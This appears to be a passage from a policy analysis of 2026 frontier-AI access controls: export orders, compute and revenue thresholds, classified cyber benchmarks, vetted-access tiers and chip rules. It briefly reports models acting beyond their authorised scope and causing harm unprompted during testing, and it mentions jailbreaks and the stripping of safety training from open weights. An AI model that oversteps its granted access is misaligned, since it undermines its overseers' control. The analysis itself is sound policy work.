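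*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) offers the government a better theory. The rules define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and a model's instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. Each dangerous answer would then be an export. But this theory supports controls only on those answers. It would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters couldn't separate them from the rest, so the legal question depends again on the disputed jailbreak. The law review essay adds that Lutnick's letter named the models but not particular outputs.

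Another difficulty is that the licence requirement covered every foreign person in the world, while the rule on military intelligence concerns specific countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the finding of risk has a factual basis in the models' reported abilities, but calls the worldwide requirement unprecedented on these grounds.

Nationality is also a poor basis for restricting access to an online service. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* notes that users aren't asked their citizenship when they sign up, that they can easily disguise their location, and that nothing stopped an American from forwarding the model's answers abroad. The rule could most reliably identify Anthropic's own foreign employees, and Rozenshtein thinks the company might have needed some of them to fix the problem.

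On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer with staff in Canada, sued to have the order set aside, arguing among other things that it exceeded the government's statutory powers. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, which may leave the court little to decide and the legal question unresolved for any future order. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal". Those tools work best on a service that an American company can switch off, and they could do nothing about Kimi K2.7, which anyone could already download and which had reproduced the demonstrated exploit.

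## How laws and company policies decide which models to treat alike

The June order named two models, so Lutnick did not have to say how they differed from the rest. A standing rule has to define a class by some feature that officials or companies can check, and it treats every model in the class alike, whatever their other differences. Lawmakers, agencies and companies have used training compute, the developer's revenue, test results, and comparison with an already assessed model. Each feature tracks only part of the expected harm from a release.

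### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶, and New York uses the same figure. Legislators like this measure because a developer can estimate it before the model exists and can't lower it by having the model do badly on a test.

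For the main stage of training, a common estimate is

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Active parameters are the ones a model uses for each token, which in many recent models are a small fraction of the total. Three developers of open-weight models have published both numbers:

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
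| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Z.ai's GLM-5 (2026) | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10²⁴ |

Only Llama exceeds the EU threshold, and none of the three models comes near the state threshold. The EU's presumption therefore covers Llama but not V3, even though DeepSeek reported that V3 beat Llama on most tests with less than a tenth of the compute.

GLM-5.3 is a more serious case because anyone can download it and it nearly tied Mythos Preview, a restricted model, at building exploits. Its base model has about 700 billion parameters, roughly as many as GLM-5. If training that base took a similar amount of compute, the later reinforcement learning would have to add nearly 50% more to reach the EU's compute threshold, and the model would still be far below the state threshold. California's definition would then exclude GLM-5.3.

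The smallest model that AISLE tested on the FreeBSD flaw is even further below either compute threshold. With 3.6 billion active parameters, it would have needed about 460 trillion training tokens to reach 10²⁵ operations, about 30 times as many as DeepSeek-V3. Yet it could find the flaw when run inside AISLE's scanner. A training compute threshold doesn't measure what a small model can do with good software around it or a large token budget during use.

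Compute thresholds also group together models that differ in risk. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights and therefore the same training compute, so no compute threshold could put them in different classes.

The EU partly addresses this by treating its threshold as a presumption. A developer can try to rebut it, and the European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold based on other evidence, such as benchmark results or the number of users. In California, the threshold is part of the definition of a frontier model, so a regulator who finds a dangerous model below it can't add that model without a change in the law.

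### The developer's revenue

SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates. Illinois's SB 315 and Anthropic's draft federal bill also use revenue tests. The usual reason is that a start-up can't afford the audits and reports that Google can.

Revenue is also loosely related to risk. A company with large sales probably has many users, and so more people who might misuse the model and more chances for it to cause accidents. But Meta's revenue, which comes mostly from advertising, would put it over any such threshold even if its model were mediocre, while a well-funded laboratory with no product yet has no revenue, however capable its model. Z.ai reported revenue of about 312 million yuan (roughly $43 million) for 2024, less than a tenth of California's threshold. Two developers could therefore publish the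 same weights, and only one would face the full set of duties because of its higher revenue.

A company that gives away its model's weights can reach many users and earn little. A revenue test is therefore least informative about open-weight releases, which nobody can reverse.

### A classified test of cyber skill

The White House's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, selects models by what they can do. Section 3 directs agencies to build a classified benchmarking process for advanced cyber capabilities and to set the threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. A developer may ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up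 to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government choose together.

The 30 days therefore come before the release to partners, which may come well before any public release. The order doesn't limit the time between the two releases.

A cyber test measures what worries the government much more directly than compute or revenue does. It could cover a small model with unusual skill, and it would exclude a large model that is poor at attacks. It would also exclude a model that is weak at hacking but could help make a pathogen. Because the test measures ability, it can't by itself distinguish two equally capable models with different safeguards, though officials could consider safeguards when choosing partners. Scores also depend on the tools and budget testers allow, so a threshold means little unless those are specified.

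Keeping the benchmark secret makes it harder for developers to train a model to do well or badly on its tasks. But it also means that developers can't plan for the threshold, and outsiders can't tell whether two similar models got the same decision. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides who meets it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors, while cleared agencies keep the final decision. These centres already hold defence contracts and don't depend on money from AI developers. However, adding an assessor would take time, and the whole review lasts 30 days.

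Participation is voluntary, and under the order section 3 cannot be read as authority for mandatory licensing. But that limit applies only to section 3. Ten days after the President signed the order, Lutnick used export law to impose a licence requirement on Anthropic. A company deciding whether to volunteer a model has to consider how the government could respond to a refusal, which is partly why critics say the scheme amounts to licensing.

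The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists three ways a voluntary scheme could leave gaps: major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risks. It also warns that files on the most capable models, once gathered in federal systems, would become a target for attackers.

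### The framework of August 2026

Officials met the 1 August deadline for finishing the framework that puts section 3 into practice. They presented it to selected companies at the White House on 4 August but did not publish it. Outsiders have learned about its content only from people who attended or were briefed afterwards.

According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), a covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks, though the sources said the last two criteria were not clearly defined. Officials from several agencies would review the model, which would stay in a high-security environment with limited employee access and detailed logs of who used it. They encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. This would avoid a problem from the spring, when an early checkpoint made Mythos Preview look about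 as capable as GPT-5.5.

If this account is right, the framework added two conditions to the one in the order, which change the class considerably. "State-of-the-art" is a relative test, whereas a benchmark threshold is absolute. A closed model finished next year that was exactly as good at attacks as Mythos 5 was in June 2026 would pass the same cyber threshold, but it might no longer be state-of-the-art and so might not count as covered. Excluding it would be sensible if everyone could already get an equally capable model, but a mistake if models that capable were still available only to vetted users.

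The limits on employees' use of a model could help most against harm that a model causes unprompted, since the summer's incidents happened during testing, not during customer use. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, points out that many earlier proposals had neglected companies' own use of unreleased models. But the limits reportedly apply during the review, so a company could use the model internally for months before submitting it.

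### Leaving out open-weight models

The framework reportedly states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported this exemption. It may not last, as *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) cites people familiar with the meeting who said officials were considering adding open models to the framework.

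So a closed model at the level of Mythos Preview could be covered while GLM-5.3, its near equal at exploits, could not. This is backwards in terms of risk, because review before release matters most for a model that the developer can't change or withdraw afterwards.

The practical loss is smaller than that suggests, at least for now. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and their developers have little reason to hand them to the NSA for a month. The leading American open-weight model in December, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind the closed models at release, so it might not have met the threshold. The exemption will matter more if an American company releases an open-weight model nearly as capable as the best closed ones.

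Not all open developers welcome being left out. Nolan reports that some are unsure whether they could submit a model if they wanted to, and that some fear customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. Others think companies trying to catch up will benefit because they will face fewer obstacles.

Officials have discussed a different approach, which groups models by country of origin. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters report from November, describes a plan to make American companies publicly disclose their use of Chinese models. One example was Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service and says it runs its few Chinese models only through approved American providers. Such a rule would treat a customer-service assistant and an exploit-writing tool alike if both came from China, and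 it would do nothing about a criminal who downloads either. It may still serve its purpose of reducing American companies' dependence on Chinese suppliers. At the time of the report, the government had not restricted any Chinese AI company.

### Secrecy and the lawsuit

The order makes the benchmark and the threshold classified, but not the framework. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), a White House official said the government doesn't have to share a document with everyone just because it is unclassified. Others defended the secrecy by citing national security and saying the framework was still changing.

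Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but no good reason to hide how the programme works. This distinction seems right, because publishing the definition of a trusted partner or the steps of a review wouldn't help anyone train a model to pass a hidden test. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan, who is co-sponsoring a bill to put frontier AI under a civilian agency, objected to burying it in the national security apparatus.

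Secrecy also works against a voluntary scheme. Semafor reported in August that companies outside the briefing might not opt in because they knew too little about it. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), more than two dozen groups asked on 9 September for the framework to be published. The groups, which ranged from Americans for Prosperity on the right to Public Citizen on the left (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*), argued that the secrecy could entrench the largest laboratories. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) takes up the same argument. The largest laboratories would have this advantage if customers or officials came to treat a completed review as a mark of quality, but outsiders can't yet tell whether they do.

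Protect Democracy, a non-profit, asked for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued at the start of September, as Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, explains. The government's reply came on 30 October. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the letter and the index of records that came with it. The government had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and refused to release any part of them:

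- the framework itself, seven pages dated 31 July
- a seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security from 24 May, which the government cites as its record of the legal authority
- 28 records, nearly all of them emails to AI companies, naming trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model

The government withheld the framework partly under the exemption for national security secrets, although the official quoted in August had described it as unclassified. Either someone classified it later or the official was speaking imprecisely. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reported the refusal and noted that it followed a September agreement between the two sides. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the exemptions as of 6 November.

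The emails listed in the index begin on 25 June, more than a month before the framework existed and one day before OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to approved customers. Officials were therefore clearing named users for a "covered" model before they had finished deciding what the term meant. The government says it withheld the emails because the partners come from customer lists that companies submitted in confidence, which fits OpenAI's account of having shared its customers' names. The word "cleared" fits Altman's complaint that the government was picking the customers.

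It is also unclear whether foreign governments can be partners. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with them. Such a restriction could affect the UK institute whose tests supply much of the public evidence on models' cyber skills.

A second arrangement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, applies only to the companies that signed it. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page document that six companies signed on 29 September, with commitments on internal controls, audits and outside evaluation. The six are SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that, after a meeting on 3 December, the signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the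 month and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. A signature does not indicate how capable a company's models are, and a company that builds an equally capable model without signing has made none of these commitments.

### Company capability levels

Companies also sort their own models into classes. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical. A High model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and a Critical model could open new ones. High models need sufficient safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development. Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds cover only chemical and biological weapons.

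| Ability | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Helping someone with a basic technical background make a known biological or chemical weapon | High | CB-1 |
| Helping to create a novel one | Critical | CB-2 |
| Automating attacks on well-defended computer systems | High or Critical, depending on how far | No formal threshold in its 2025 policy |

OpenAI's High level in biology is close to CB-1, but its Critical level matches CB-2 less well. Critical also covers a model that could carry out the whole engineering or synthesis of a biological threat through connected equipment, without a person, even if the threat is already known. A model could therefore reach Critical while staying below CB-2.

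OpenAI's and Anthropic's labels can't be compared at all for cyber capabilities. One way a model can reach Critical in OpenAI's framework is by being able to find unknown flaws and build working exploits for them in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. Anthropic's levels don't establish whether Mythos 5 meets that description.

Even matching labels can rest on different evidence. OpenAI defines its High level in biology by how much a model helps beyond the tools available in 2021, while another company might compare against today's tools. A company may also apply a label because it can't rule a danger out. OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology in July 2025 without definite evidence that it could help a novice enough to meet that threshold, and Anthropic had put Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections two months earlier on similar grounds. Both decisions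 were reasonable, but a regulator who put every High or CB-1 model into one class would group some models that have shown dangerous capabilities with others labeled as a precaution, and would leave out models whose developers were less cautious.

### Comparison with a model already assessed

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lets signatories do less for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with regard to a particular risk. For example, they can go without independent external evaluators for that risk. A model may qualify for biological risk but not for cyber risk.

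The reference model must normally have gone through the Code's full assessment, with its risks found acceptable and a report sent to the EU's AI Office. The signatory must have enough visibility into the model's architecture, capabilities, propensities, safeguards and affordances (the tools and forms of access it comes with). There must also be no other good reason to think its risks unacceptable.

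The new model then has to pass three tests against it:

1. The signatory doesn't foresee any materially different way in which the harm could come about.
2. Its scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks are all at or below the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error.
3. There is no known difference in architecture, capabilities, propensities, affordances or safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk, and no other reason to expect an increase.

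This comes closer to risk equivalence than any of the thresholds do, because equal scores are only one of its three conditions. If Anthropic had put Mythos 5 through the full process and found its risks acceptable, Fable 5 could qualify against it, because Fable 5 has the same weights and more safeguards. Mythos 5 could not qualify against Fable 5 despite equal scores, because it lacks Fable 5's classifiers, a known difference that raises the risk. GLM-5.3 would fail against Mythos Preview even if their exploit scores were identical, since anyone can download GLM-5.3 and remove its safeguards.

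The condition on scores is hard to apply because scores vary by chance. If two models are equally capable and chance decides which scores higher on each of ten independent benchmarks, the new model would score at or below the reference on all ten only about once in a thousand tries. In practice, the outcome therefore depends on the margin of error allowed. A generous margin would admit models that are slightly better than the reference on every benchmark, and a strict one would exclude nearly all models that are equal to it.

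Requiring the reference model to have gone through the full assessment also stops the class from widening through a chain of small differences. If model B skips part of the assessment because it resembles model A, then on a strict reading model C can't qualify by resembling B.

The Code's text doesn't require the reference model to be the signatory's own, but the visibility condition nearly does. The Code assumes that a signatory has visibility into models it developed, and into others only where it has all the information it needs, including the parameters. Google doesn't have Claude's parameters, and Anthropic has no reason to share them. Another company's open-weight model is a more plausible reference, since a signatory can run and examine it, but only if someone has taken that model through the Code's process. Even then, the signatory often wouldn't know how the developer trained the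 model and would need a wider safety margin to compensate.

An AI Office that receives reports from many developers could make comparisons that the developers can't make themselves, but the Code doesn't call for this.

### The Pentagon's choice of suppliers

A buyer who replaces one model with another also assumes that the two are alike enough for the buyer's purposes. In July 2025 the US Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. In 2026, after the dispute over domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon excluded Anthropic and contracted with other suppliers for its classified networks.

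The disagreement was about terms of use rather than ability. The Pentagon wanted a supplier that would accept its terms, and it assumed that the others' models were good enough for the work, not that they were equally capable. Little is lost by replacing a better model with an adequate one for drafting reports or searching intelligence files. The loss may be large for finding flaws in an adversary's software, where the gap between leading models has at times been wide.

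There is little public evidence on how hard it is to switch models. The clearest sign is that the President's instruction to stop using Anthropic's products gave the department up to six months to phase them out. Before staff on a classified network can use a new model, it has to gain security approval, and engineers have to adapt and retest the software they built around the old one. Six months is also about as long as the best open-weight models take to catch up with a leading closed one on cyber tasks, so a buyer can spend most of a model generation replacing its supplier. Using several suppliers at once makes the next change easier, but the buyer has to pay to approve and maintain each one.

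By contrast, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which President Trump issued on 5 June, directs the national security agencies to "make the most advanced frontier models broadly available to national security professionals", according to the Congressional Research Service. If Mythos 5 was the strongest cyber model in the world, as Anthropic claimed that month, an agency that could not buy from Anthropic could not fully carry out the instruction for cyber work.

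A week later, Commerce decided that the same company's models were too dangerous for any foreign person to use without a licence. The Pentagon had treated Anthropic's models as replaceable, but Commerce's order made sense only if foreign users could not easily replace them. Both departments could be right if the Pentagon was concerned with general work and Commerce with cyberattacks, but neither published a comparison of the models on the relevant tasks.

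## Which access controls fit which differences between models

An access rule that lowers the risk from one model may do nothing about another that is just as dangerous, which weakens the case for applying the same rule to all models that pose similar risks. Which controls work for a model depends on what other models can do, how well its safeguards hold and whether its weights are public.

### Four cases

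Three of the cases below arose in 2026. No open-weight model has yet been more capable than the best closed models, but a government that waits until one is will have few controls left.

| Case | Example | Controls that still reduce risk | What they cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A closed model is clearly ahead of all others | Mythos Preview at building exploits, April 2026 | Guarding the weights, vetted access, testing before wider release | Unselected defenders go without, and the benefit shrinks as rivals catch up |
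| Two closed models are alike in capability, with unequal safeguards | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | General release for the guarded model, vetted access for the other | Filters block honest requests, and testers have to keep checking them |
| An open-weight model matches a closed one | GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview at building exploits | Limits on skills the open model lacks, checks by hosting companies, faster repairs | Limits on the matched skill burden defenders for little gain |
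| An open-weight model leads | None yet | Testing, delay or removal of dangerous skills before publication; afterwards only chips and hosting | Users wait or get a weaker model, and nobody can correct a mistaken release |

Restricting a clear leader does the most good, but only while the lead lasts, so the restriction needs a date for review.

When two closed models differ mainly in their safeguards, restricting both is wasteful. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 attackers try to use model A, its safeguards let 40% of them through, and its help raises the chance of success by 20 percentage points for each attacker who gets through. Model A then adds 80 successful attacks. Model B is equally capable, but its safeguards let only 2% through. If the government withdraws A and every attacker moves to B, the extra attacks fall to four. Withdrawing B as well would prevent those four but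 take the model away from all its honest users. The government could instead require A's developer to match B's safeguards, which would also cut the extra attacks to four and leave both models available.

Once an open-weight model matches a closed one at some task, the closed model's developer can still withhold skills that the open model lacks, such as carrying out a long attack on a network. In practice, it is hard to separate these skills from those the open model already has, because a long attack consists of short steps, many of which the open model can do.

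### How vetted access works

Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak both give security specialists more than the public gets. Anthropic picked its partners, at first about 50 organisations that included Microsoft, Apple and Google. OpenAI takes applications from individuals as well as organisations for Daybreak, which has taken in its Trusted Access for Cyber scheme. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes the two tiers that the company set up in August:

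- Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders OpenAI's general models without the filters that screen cyber requests. OpenAI recommends it for finding flaws, reviewing code, analysing malware and checking repairs.
- Daybreak Red gives access to models trained for security work. It is for teams whose authorised work includes building exploits or simulating attacks.

OpenAI measured how often its models complete requests for advanced work, such as combining several flaws into one attack or gaining more control over a system than an account should have:

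| Access | Model | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| General public | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.5% |
| Daybreak Blue | GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters | 2.0% |
| Daybreak Red | GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| Daybreak Red | GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

On this test, Blue access adds almost nothing, because the model still refuses. But the test covers work OpenAI reserves for Red, so it doesn't show how much Blue helps with ordinary defence. Someone planning an advanced attack would gain little from stealing a Blue account and much more from stealing a Red one.

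The model in the stricter tier isn't always the more capable one. GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue access did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber on ExploitBench's standard setting and on an OpenAI test of finding and reporting flaws. OpenAI rated both models High, but not Critical, for cyber capability. It gave them different forms of access largely because GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses far less often, a difference in risk that capability tests would not reveal.

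For both tiers, OpenAI checks applicants' identities, monitors their use, restricts permitted uses and requires them to attest that their work is authorised. Since 1 September it has also required individual members to sign in with a physical security key. The keys matter more as a programme grows. If each of 5,000 accounts had a 0.1% chance of being stolen in a year, the chance of at least one theft would be 99%. If the keys cut the chance per account to 0.01%, the chance of at least one theft would fall to 39%. When an account is stolen, monitoring has to catch the thief before they do much harm.

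According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), the members Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks may also build the models into security products and services for their own customers. This is probably the quickest way to reach small firms that would never apply themselves, but OpenAI then relies on its partners to know who is using the products and for what.

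OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical and released it first to vetted Daybreak participants. TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports that paying ChatGPT users, who had expected immediate access, complained, and that Altman apologised and promised broader access soon. In November OpenAI restricted a newer model, GPT-6 Cyber, more tightly, at first giving access only to selected Red customers. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks in a test of remote attacks, while Astra with Blue access refused all of them. OpenAI also rated GPT-6 Cyber Critical, so the rating alone doesn't determine who gets access to a model.

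GPT-6 Cyber also comes with tighter supervision. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) lists further identity checks, monitoring for misaligned behaviour and more frequent check-ins with OpenAI during high-risk requests. These controls address both misuse by customers and harm that the model might cause unprompted. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Cyber stayed out of services beyond its authorised scope 99.93% of the time without special instructions, compared with 94.49% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. Its training had included a simulation of the Hugging Face break-in, so it may do less well in situations less like its training.

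OpenAI also restricts access to GPT-Rosalind, its life-sciences model, because of biosecurity concerns. Countermeasures in biology take so long that a programme like this can't count on a short delay being enough to prepare defences, and has to rely more on keeping dangerous users out for years.

### What the programmes have found

Mozilla's 271 fixes to Firefox are the best-known result of Glasswing. R&D World reports that Mythos Preview flagged more than 10,000 previously unknown flaws of high or critical severity across about 50 partners, an average of about 200 per partner. Cloudflare's team judged the model's false-alarm rate to be better than human testers'.

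In November, about six months after Mozilla's repairs, GPT-6 Cyber found 81 more flaws in Firefox that Mozilla rated high severity. Newer code may have introduced some of them, but the first search probably missed others. A second strong model can therefore help defenders even where the first has already searched, which is a reason to give them several models, not just the highest-scoring one.

GPT-6 Cyber also built working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. GPT-5.6 Sol built 166 with the same testing system. The Vanguard USA, relaying CyberScoop, reported that the owners had patched all the flaws, but ETV Bharat reported that OpenAI had sent the maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches and was still working on other fixes. Any flaws still unpatched would be a danger if the list leaked.

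These figures come from the companies or their partners, and none has a comparison group, so they don't show how many of the flaws defenders would have found with a model that anyone can use.

### Who goes without

The Linux search cost $1.2 million, or about $1,300 for each working exploit, according to TechCrunch's reporting in The Vanguard USA. A large vendor can easily afford that, but many volunteer projects cannot. A smaller firm may therefore gain little from approval alone. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* announced $1 billion in September for subsidised access, training and technical support for defenders of essential services, in the United States and abroad. Some security researchers still complain that the limits on Blue leave them worse off than attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed.

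When only US organisations can use a model, allied governments lose security benefits that money can't replace. When an American partner repairs Firefox or Linux, users in every country benefit, but no partner has a reason to check the software behind another country's tax system or railways. Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies* reported in July that only selected US organisations could use Mythos. An ally without access can't scan its own systems with the model or test for itself how dangerous the model is, and it has to plan for the possibility that Washington will withdraw access again.

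The June order made no exception for allies and relied on a fact about users that Anthropic could not check in time. A column in Business Standard called it "completely unimplementable", pointing to the many non-citizens among the staff working on the models. Companies can verify identities, as Daybreak does for a programme with thousands of members, but Daybreak does so before granting access. Doing the same for a public service would mean collecting identity documents from every user, and the company would still learn little about what each person intended to do.

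Secretly screening users by location has its own drawbacks, since a customer who discovers one hidden check may reasonably suspect others. In March, Anthropic added code to its programming tool, Claude Code, to detect users in China or with links to Chinese AI laboratories. It wanted to stop them from copying its models' abilities through distillation. The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* reports that a developer found the code, Alibaba banned its employees from using the tool, and Anthropic said it would remove the code.

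### Rules set by model, capability, user or country

| Rule set by | Example | What the rule overlooks |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The June order | Other models that can do the same, and the next release |
| Capability | The classified cyber threshold, or Fable 5's cyber filters | With a threshold, differences in safeguards; with filters, the user's purpose |
| User | Glasswing and Daybreak | Stolen accounts and use by a member's customers |
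| Country | The 2025 AI Diffusion Rule | Dangerous people in friendly countries and harmless ones elsewhere |

Rules that name a specific model are the quickest to write, but they also go out of date fastest. R&D World cites a tracker that put the median gap between a leading laboratory's frontier releases at 49 days in 2026, compared with about 170 in 2023. Rules based on capability can restrict only part of what a model does. For example, Fable 5 helps with ordinary programming but hands flagged cyber requests to an older model, so honest users lose less. Rules based on who the user is help most when the same request could come from an attacker or a defender.

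Country-based rules suit dangers that come from governments. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025, required a licence to export closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) explains that officials would have presumed approval for 18 friendly destinations, such as Britain, Japan and Taiwan, and denial for the rest. The government never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026. The rule treated allies better than the June order did, but did not restrict open-weight models, which need no export licence once they are public.

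Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose combining several of these bases in one system. They define three tiers. Models for learning would be open to everyone, including as open weights. Models for research and development would come with registration and monitoring that tighten as capability rises. Frontier models would go only to vetted organisations, and nobody could publish their weights. An independent evaluation body would assign the tier, with

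tier = max(capability, autonomy, domain, usage and safety)

Each term is scored from one to three, and the highest score sets the system's tier. The autonomy term, which most existing rules lack, is lower for systems that only answer prompts than for systems that work for long periods with authority to act, or that can acquire resources and start other agents. Two systems built on the same weights could therefore be in different tiers if one answers questions and the other runs unattended on a company's network.

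The same formula handles safeguards badly. The highest term sets the tier, so good safeguards can never move a model down. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same capability, so both would be in the frontier tier, and the public would lose Fable 5 despite its filters. Elsewhere in the proposal, Toh and Jain define the permitted breadth of access as the widest at which expected risk stays below a regulator's limit. That rule would let a well-guarded model reach more people and fits the evidence on unequal safeguards better, but it is harder to apply because a regulator would have to estimate the risk rather than just look up a tier.

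Toh and Jain accept that tiers concentrate capability in fewer hands, that weights leak, and that some developers will publish theirs regardless. Their system would make uncontrolled frontier models rarer but couldn't prevent them entirely.

### What remains after weights are public

Vetting and trained refusals do little once anyone can download a model. Toh and Jain cite researchers who stripped the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with less than $200 of computing. Governments and companies can still act on hosting services, the chips that train and run the model, and the decision to publish the next model.

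A company that hosts an open model can check its customers and filter requests, but attackers can move to a host that doesn't. This is a strong reason to apply one rule to all hosts, though the rule would still miss smaller models that attackers run on their own machines.

The US rule of November 2026 concerns chips. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced American AI chips, but could apparently rent time on them abroad. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of such chips as data centres there sold computing power to China. On 16 November, BIS released a rule against this remote access. It was due to take effect on 19 November, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

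Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in certain countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the countries include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and that the threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The rule covers a company if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of these countries, so a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore is covered. Operators that already supply such companies have 90 days to get a licence. If an operator can't provide enough information about its customers, BIS will presume that the supplier knows of a violation.

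The threshold is small compared with the computing power needed to train a leading model, but large compared with what is needed to run one. BIS's measure multiplies trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, so 12 million units at 16 bits is 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. At 40% efficiency, matching the estimated 6.8 × 10²⁴ operations behind GLM-5's main training would take about nine months. A developer that wants to keep up needs far more computing power. But the same 750 chips could run 11 copies of Kimi K3 at 64 chips each. The rule can therefore slow the development of the next open-weight model, but it hardly affects an attacker using one that has already been released.

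A customer could try to evade the rule by spreading its rentals over several sites. The rule counts linked data centres together, but each operator would have to discover the link. Computing used only for systems that rank or recommend commercial products and content is exempt, although the same chips can train a chatbot. The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously advised that selling computing capacity was outside its rules, and had urged Congress to give it authority over such sales. Congress has not done so. BIS nevertheless maintains that a 2023 rule already barred the practice.

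The rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever the customer wants them for. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports. Shipping chips to a Brazilian company's data centre would therefore require a licence even if it had no Chinese customers, while shipping them to an American competitor in Brazil would not, provided the supplier filed the reports.

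### China's restrictions on its own models

No one can control access to open weights after publication, and for the strongest open models, Chinese companies and their government decide whether to publish. In July, Reuters reported that China's Ministry of Commerce had spent a month discussing limits on foreign access with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. The talks covered closed and open-weight models, including some not yet released. Such limits would hurt companies that have won foreign customers by giving models away.

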